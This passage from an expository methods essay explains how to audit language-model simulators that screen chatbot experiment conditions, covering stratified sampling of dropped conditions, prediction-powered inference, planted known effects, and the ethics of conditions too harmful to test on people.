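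The 71.5 percent doesn't apply to all the rejected applicants, though. The 705 hopeless cases had no chance of being drawn, so the experiment provides no information about them. The officers, who lost money when loans went bad, approved only 53 percent of the applicants the computer told them to approve, presumably favoring those they trusted most. A research team could spoil its audit in the same two ways, by excluding absurd-looking conditions before the draw or by quietly replacing them afterward. Either would reintroduce the judgment that the audit is supposed to check.

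### What an audit can't find

An audit samples only from the conditions the team proposed. If nobody proposed a chatbot that remembers users' birthdays, no sample of dropped conditions will include one. Gilbert's order has the same limit, since it assumes that the parties collected the right documents and tests only how well they searched them. An audit's figure can even improve as the list of proposed conditions gets worse, as it would for the team in the earlier example that proposed fewer slow conditions in each round.

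An audit also can't find effects on outcomes that the team doesn't measure. In that example, the screening missed 4 effects that arise in one conversation and 8 that take weeks. If the human tests lasted only one session, they would detect none of the slow effects, in the audit or among the passed conditions. The team would then estimate about 4 missed effects instead of 12, and a sensitivity of 87 percent instead of 70. Following the same 30 conditions for six weeks could correct this error, while auditing more conditions in single sessions would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

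## Which screened-out conditions should be tested when budgets and ethics limit the audit?

A simple random audit mostly tests the kinds of conditions that the simulator already handles well. In the example of 200 conditions, the screening missed 12 real effects. Eight of them were slow effects, among the 40 dropped conditions that aim to change people over weeks. If the team draws 30 of the 140 dropped conditions at random, there is about a 14 percent chance that the sample contains none of those eight. In that case, the team would see a low miss rate and no sign that its simulator can't show slow effects.

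### Testing some kinds more heavily

The team can avoid this with stratified sampling, which means sorting the dropped conditions into groups and drawing a set number at random from each. If it draws 15 of the 40 slow conditions and 15 of the 100 fast ones, the chance that the sample includes none of the missed slow effects falls to 1.4 percent.

The results then need to be weighted. Each audited slow condition represents 40/15 = 2.67 dropped conditions, and each fast one represents 100/15 = 6.67. If the audit finds three effects among the slow conditions and one among the fast, the estimate is 3 × 2.67 + 1 × 6.67 = 14.7 missed effects. Weighting all 30 conditions equally would give a higher estimate of 18.7, because slow conditions make up half of the sample but less than a third of the dropped conditions.

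Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, describe the usual rule for dividing tests between groups:

tests in a group ∝ size of the group × standard deviation within it

For a yes-or-no result, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of conditions in the group that have real effects. If *p* is 20 percent for slow conditions and 4 percent for fast ones, multiplying each group's size by its standard deviation gives 16 and 19.6, so about 13 or 14 of the 30 tests should go to slow conditions. The team doesn't know *p* in advance, but a rough guess is good enough.

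| Audit of 30 | Chance of including no missed slow effect | Standard error, missed slow effects | Standard error, all missed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 14% | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 15 slow, 15 fast | 1.4% | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 20 slow, 10 fast | 0.2% | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 slow, 28 fast | 64% | 11.2 | 11.6 |

The last row shows what could happen if the team used the simulated effects to decide which conditions to test. A simulator that can't show slow effects ranks conditions with slow effects near the bottom, so they would get almost no tests. Skalnes and Oberst found that sampling weights based on a very bad predictor can be worse than simple random sampling. The reasons for testing a group more heavily should therefore come from outside the simulator being audited.

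A known blind spot is one reason to sample some screened-out conditions more heavily, and severity is another. If one group of conditions would do four times as much harm as another and is equally likely to work, the team should sample it at four times the rate if it wants to estimate the total harm it missed. Disagreement between simulators is a third reason, because a condition that a second simulator would have passed is more likely to work. But two simulators with the same blind spot miss the same effects, so disagreement can't be the only guide.

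The team can also give each condition its own probability of being selected. The simplest way is to toss a weighted coin for each one, but then the size of the audit is random. With 140 conditions that each have a 30/140 chance of selection, the standard deviation of the audit's size is almost 5 conditions, or about 1,900 people. Skalnes and Oberst recommend adjusting the coins' weights and then redrawing until the sample has exactly the planned size, with the adjustment chosen so that each condition keeps its intended probability. They prove that in large samples this method is never less precise than the simple coin tosses.

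Every screened-out condition should have a chance of being tested, and that chance should not be very small. If the team draws a condition that had a 2 percent chance of being tested and it works, it counts 50 times, so that one result could dominate the estimate of false negatives. With a minimum chance of 10 percent, no condition counts more than 10 times.

Even a well-planned audit must be fairly large to give a strong guarantee. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that ruling out *m* or more misses among *N* dropped items, wherever they lie, requires on the order of *N*/*m* tests, no matter how the audit chooses the next item. By their formula, if an audit of 140 dropped conditions finds no effects, 27 tests are enough to rule out 14 or more misses with 95 percent confidence, 49 to rule out seven or more,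 and 89 to rule out three or more.

### Cheaper human tests

Sharing one control group across conditions, as megastudies do, saves the most for the least loss. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a megastudy in which nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text messages about flu shots or no message.

The shared control group should be larger than the others, because every comparison uses it. For *k* conditions, the most efficient control group is about √*k* times the size of each treatment group. With 60 passed and 30 audited conditions, the team could use about 2,000 people in the control group and 216 per condition. This is as precise as using 390 in every group, but requires about 21,400 people instead of 35,500. Adding the audit to the confirmation experiment then requires about 6,500 extra people instead of 11,700.

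The drawback is that a chance error in the shared control group affects every comparison. With equal groups, the errors of any two comparisons correlate at 0.5, and the larger control group reduces this to about 0.1. Duckworth and Milkman also warn that an error in running the experiment can spoil many studies at once, and that all the treatments must fit the same format, so a six-week condition can't share a control group with a single conversation.

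Stopping early saves less. Suppose the team tests each audited condition on 195 people per group and continues to 390 only if the estimated effect is above zero. Half of the ineffective conditions would stop at 195, which saves a quarter of the participants needed to test all the ineffective ones. But the team would also drop about 2 percent of conditions with an effect of 0.2 SD, 16 percent of those with an effect of 0.1 SD, and conditions with effects in the unexpected direction.

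Several conditions can share the same participants if one chatbot can have all their features. Suppose ten dropped conditions each add one feature, such as remembering birthdays. A program could switch each feature on or off at random for each of 780 people, so that each feature is on for about 390 of them. Ten separate groups and a control, with 390 people each, would need 4,290 people. But the shared design measures each feature's average effect across combinations of the others, so it can miss a feature that works only in one combination. Simulators are especially likely to miss such effects, so an audit should be able to detect them.

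### Adding simulated answers to human ones

Simulated answers can make a human test more precise even when the simulator is wrong about the treatment. A common form of statistical calibration, called prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

estimated average = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people tested

If the predictions are 10 points too high on average, the second term is −10 and removes the error. What remains uncertain is the part of people's answers that the model can't predict. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the gain as

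effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *R*²)

where *n* is the number of people tested and *R*² is the share of the variation in their answers that the predictions explain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) has the same rule from the other side: its formulas reduce the required sample by roughly *R*².

The measured gains from adding simulated responses to human data are small. Hullman and colleagues report that 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective size of a human sample from 10,000 to at most 11,275, an increase of about 13 percent. In two large surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent. Wei and Zhu found even smaller gains across 83 survey outcomes. When estimating averages, the best language models added 2.6 to 2.8 percent, while ordinary statistical models trained on earlier human answers added 7 to 12 percent.

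Hullman and colleagues give three reasons why the savings in sample size are small: the models predict people imperfectly, people are hard to predict (the same person may answer the same question differently on another day), and some of the statistical methods use the data inefficiently. The savings also depend on the square of the correlation between predicted and real answers (*R*²), so a correlation of 0.35 saves only 12 percent of the sample, and halving the sample takes a correlation of 0.71.

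Randomized experiments show a similar range. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to predict the answers of 600 people in each of two experiments on default options. Adjusting for the predictions reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 13.7 percent for green energy but only 2.1 percent for organ donation. In a test of a search algorithm on an online platform, adjusting for a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3 percent, while adjusting for each user's earlier behavior reduced it by 15.5 percent.

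The green energy experiment also shows why a team can use this method to audit the same simulator that made the predictions. The human effect was 0.25. When Arbour and colleagues used the model's predictions to fill in what each person would have answered in the other condition, the estimate was −0.20, which has the wrong sign. Yet the same predictions made the human estimate more precise without changing it, because they helped explain why some people gave higher answers than others. The correction has to be scaled to how well the predictions work, as in an ordinary regression. Without scaling, it increased the variance by 36 percent in the organ donation experiment.

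Precision may improve more when participants have written text that a model can analyze. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, reanalyzed an experiment on whether free access increases citations to scientific papers. In one setting, using a model's comparisons of the papers' abstracts improved precision as much as adding nearly 50 percent more data. That experiment studied papers rather than people, but a chatbot experiment could use messages that participants wrote before it began.

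An audit has many conditions with few people in each, so auditors might learn the correction from some conditions and apply it to the others. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proves that, in large samples, this improves on tuning the correction within each condition only if the relationship between predicted and real answers is curved. Shifting and rescaling the predictions gives no improvement over that tuning.

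van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, offer software for dividing a budget between human answers and predictions. In the audit, a 13 percent gain would reduce each group from 390 people to 345 and save about 1,350 of the 11,700. That is worth having, since predictions are cheap, but every audited condition still needs its own human participants.

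A riskier way to reduce the number of participants is to use tests that favor the direction the simulator predicts. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) develops such asymmetric tests, which need fewer people when the prediction is right and more when it is wrong. A symmetric test is safer in an audit because the simulator making the prediction has already failed to show the effect.

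### Planting effects that are already known

A team can check sensitivity without recruiting anybody by adding conditions with known human effects to the screening. If it adds 30 and 27 pass, the estimated sensitivity is 90 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 74 to 98 percent. If the screen selects conditions by rank, the team should remove the added ones before filling the places for human tests, so that they don't take places from new conditions.

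The estimate applies only to effects like the planted ones. Known effects tend to be large, published and measurable in one session, and they may appear in the model's training data. Suppose that 10 of the 30 planted conditions do and all pass, while 14 of the other 20 pass. The measured sensitivity is 80 percent, but for new conditions it is 70 percent. Rewording the planted conditions helps a little, but the model may still reproduce results from its training data.

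Planting effects that the team confirmed after screening doesn't work either, because that collection includes only effects the simulator could show. Unpublished experiments that nobody screened are much better, and so are effects found in earlier audits. Hullman and colleagues describe a more general solution to memorization, which is to list all the scenarios of interest and randomly choose which to run on people. A random audit does this for the dropped conditions.

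Planted conditions are therefore better for exposing a bad simulator than for certifying a good one. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that four weeks with a warm chatbot increased people's wish for AI companionship. If the simulator misses this effect, the team has found a blind spot at very little expense. If the simulator reproduces it, the team still has to audit the screened-out conditions.

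### Conditions too harmful to run

Some of the conditions that matter most can't go into the draw. No ethics board would let researchers assign distressed people to a chatbot that encourages them to cut off their friends. A null result in simulation doesn't make the experiment acceptable, because the audit is meant to check whether such results are wrong.

Untestable conditions cannot be selected for the audit, so the team should count them separately. Suppose that 10 of the 140 dropped conditions are untestable, and the team estimates from the audit that the other 130 include 12 missed effects. With 28 confirmed effects, sensitivity is between 56 percent (28/50, if all 10 untestable conditions have effects) and 70 percent (28/40, if none do), before accounting for sampling error.

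A milder dose can make a condition acceptable to test, and a positive result would show that the effect exists. But if halving the dose halves an effect of 0.2 SD, the experiment needs about 1,570 people per group instead of 390, exposing four times as many people. A null result is weak evidence about the full dose, because the effect may appear only above some threshold.

Recruiting only volunteers who know the risks is fairer to participants, but it can exclude the people the condition would affect. In the dieting app example, an ethics board would probably require the researchers to exclude anyone who has had an eating disorder. The experiment would then correctly find no effect in its sample, even though the message would still harm users.

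Debriefing means telling participants afterward what the researchers did and why. It can justify a short deception, such as a chatbot that confidently gives a wrong answer. A later questionnaire can check whether people still believe the answer. Researchers can't rely on debriefing to undo a habit or attachment that formed over six weeks.

Data from real use can include people whom researchers would not recruit for an experiment. Researchers can use conversation logs and user reports to establish that a harmful pattern occurs and how severe it gets, but these are much weaker evidence of its cause because nobody assigned the users to conditions. Comparisons are better when people have already been assigned at random. Lowe and colleagues reanalyzed data on 1,003 people arrested on drug charges in Washington, D.C., whom the courts had randomly assigned to judges. Some judges tend to give longer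 sentences than others, so researchers can study the effects of prison without sending anybody there for an experiment. A company that randomly assigns users to different versions of a chatbot creates similar data.

If a product already has the suspect feature, the company can also remove it for a random half of users. This exposes nobody to anything new, and it measures the effect on the people who use the product. It is probably the best option for harmful features already in use.

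### Does the audit waste participants?

A fair objection to an audit is that it uses scarce participants to test conditions that probably don't work. The table compares five plans for the 200 conditions, 40 of which have real effects. It assumes that every group, including the single shared control group, has 390 people and that the human tests make no errors.

| Plan | People | Real effects found, on average | What the team learns about missed effects |
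|---|---|---|---|
| Test the 60 that pass | 23,790 | 28 | Nothing |
| Add a random audit of 30 | 35,490 | 30.6 | A rough total |
| Add an audit of 15 slow and 15 fast | 35,490 | 31.6 | A rough total and where they are |
| Test 90 at random, without screening | 35,490 | 18 | A rough total for the 110 it leaves untested |
| Test all 200 | 78,390 | 40 | Everything |

Screening with an audit finds far more effects than testing 90 conditions at random, so a simulator that misses 30 percent of real effects is still very useful. But the stratified audit needs 3,250 people per effect found (11,700 people for 3.6 effects), while testing the conditions that passed needs about 850. If the team instead screened 100 new conditions and tested the best 30, it could expect to confirm 14 effects.

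The objection is right for a company that only wants an effective message, and such a company should skip the audit. A team that wants to know how chatbots influence people has a reason to audit, because 93 percent of its confirmed effects are fast ones and the 14 extra effects would mostly repeat what it already knows. A team that plans to report that a chatbot is safe has an even stronger reason, because its claim concerns the conditions that showed no effect.

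A team that screens repeatedly can also spread the audit across rounds. Auditing 3 conditions in each of ten rounds adds 1,170 people, or about 5 percent, to each round. The team can pool the results only while the simulator and the kinds of conditions stay the same.

Slow conditions are more expensive to test. Suppose a participant costs $5 for one session and $60 for several weeks. The allocation rule then divides each group's share by the square root of its cost, so the slow conditions' share of the tests falls from 45 to 19 percent. A team that followed this rule would save money by running fewer tests on the conditions where its simulator is least accurate. It should depart from the rule if slow harms are more serious, or set a minimum number of slow tests in advance.

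### What an audit result should change

The simulated effects of the missed conditions help to show what went wrong. After repeating the human tests to remove false alarms, the team could respond as follows:

| What the audit finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Missed effects of many kinds, with simulated effects just below the cutoff | Lower the threshold, or pass more conditions |
| Missed effects mostly of one kind, with simulated effects near zero | Repair or replace the simulator for that kind, and test it directly on people until then |
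| Real effects as common among dropped conditions as among passed ones | Stop screening that kind |
| One severe harm, however low the miss rate | Test the dropped conditions most like it |

In the example, slow conditions work equally often whether they pass or fail the screen. Among fast conditions, 52 percent of those that pass work, compared with 4 percent of those that fail. The team should therefore stop screening slow conditions and keep screening fast ones. Lowering the threshold for all conditions would mostly add fast conditions that don't work.

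The team also needs to decide how many tests it would run to find one missed effect. If it would run up to ten, it should directly test any kind of condition in which more than 10 percent of the dropped ones work. Small audits often can't show whether the rate is above that threshold. Finding 3 effects in 15 slow conditions gives an estimate of 20 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from 4 to 48 percent. Finding none in 15 fast conditions leaves rates up to 18 percent possible, and it takes about 29 tests without an effect to rule out a rate of 10 percent. When the result is inconclusive, the team should audit more conditions of that kind, under a rule written down before the first audit.

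Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a procedure for choosing the cutoff. Before the audit, the team lists a few options, such as passing 60, 80 or 100 conditions. It then calculates an upper limit on the misses for each option and picks the one that passes the fewest conditions while keeping that limit below its target. With three options, each limit must allow only a third of the total error probability, because any of the three could be too low by chance.

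A team that uses audit results to repair a simulator can't use the same results to validate the repaired version. If the team rewrites the prompt so that the simulator shows three slow effects it had missed, the new simulator will pass on those three whether or not it has improved on the rest. To measure its sensitivity, the team needs to test a new random sample of the conditions that the new simulator screens out.
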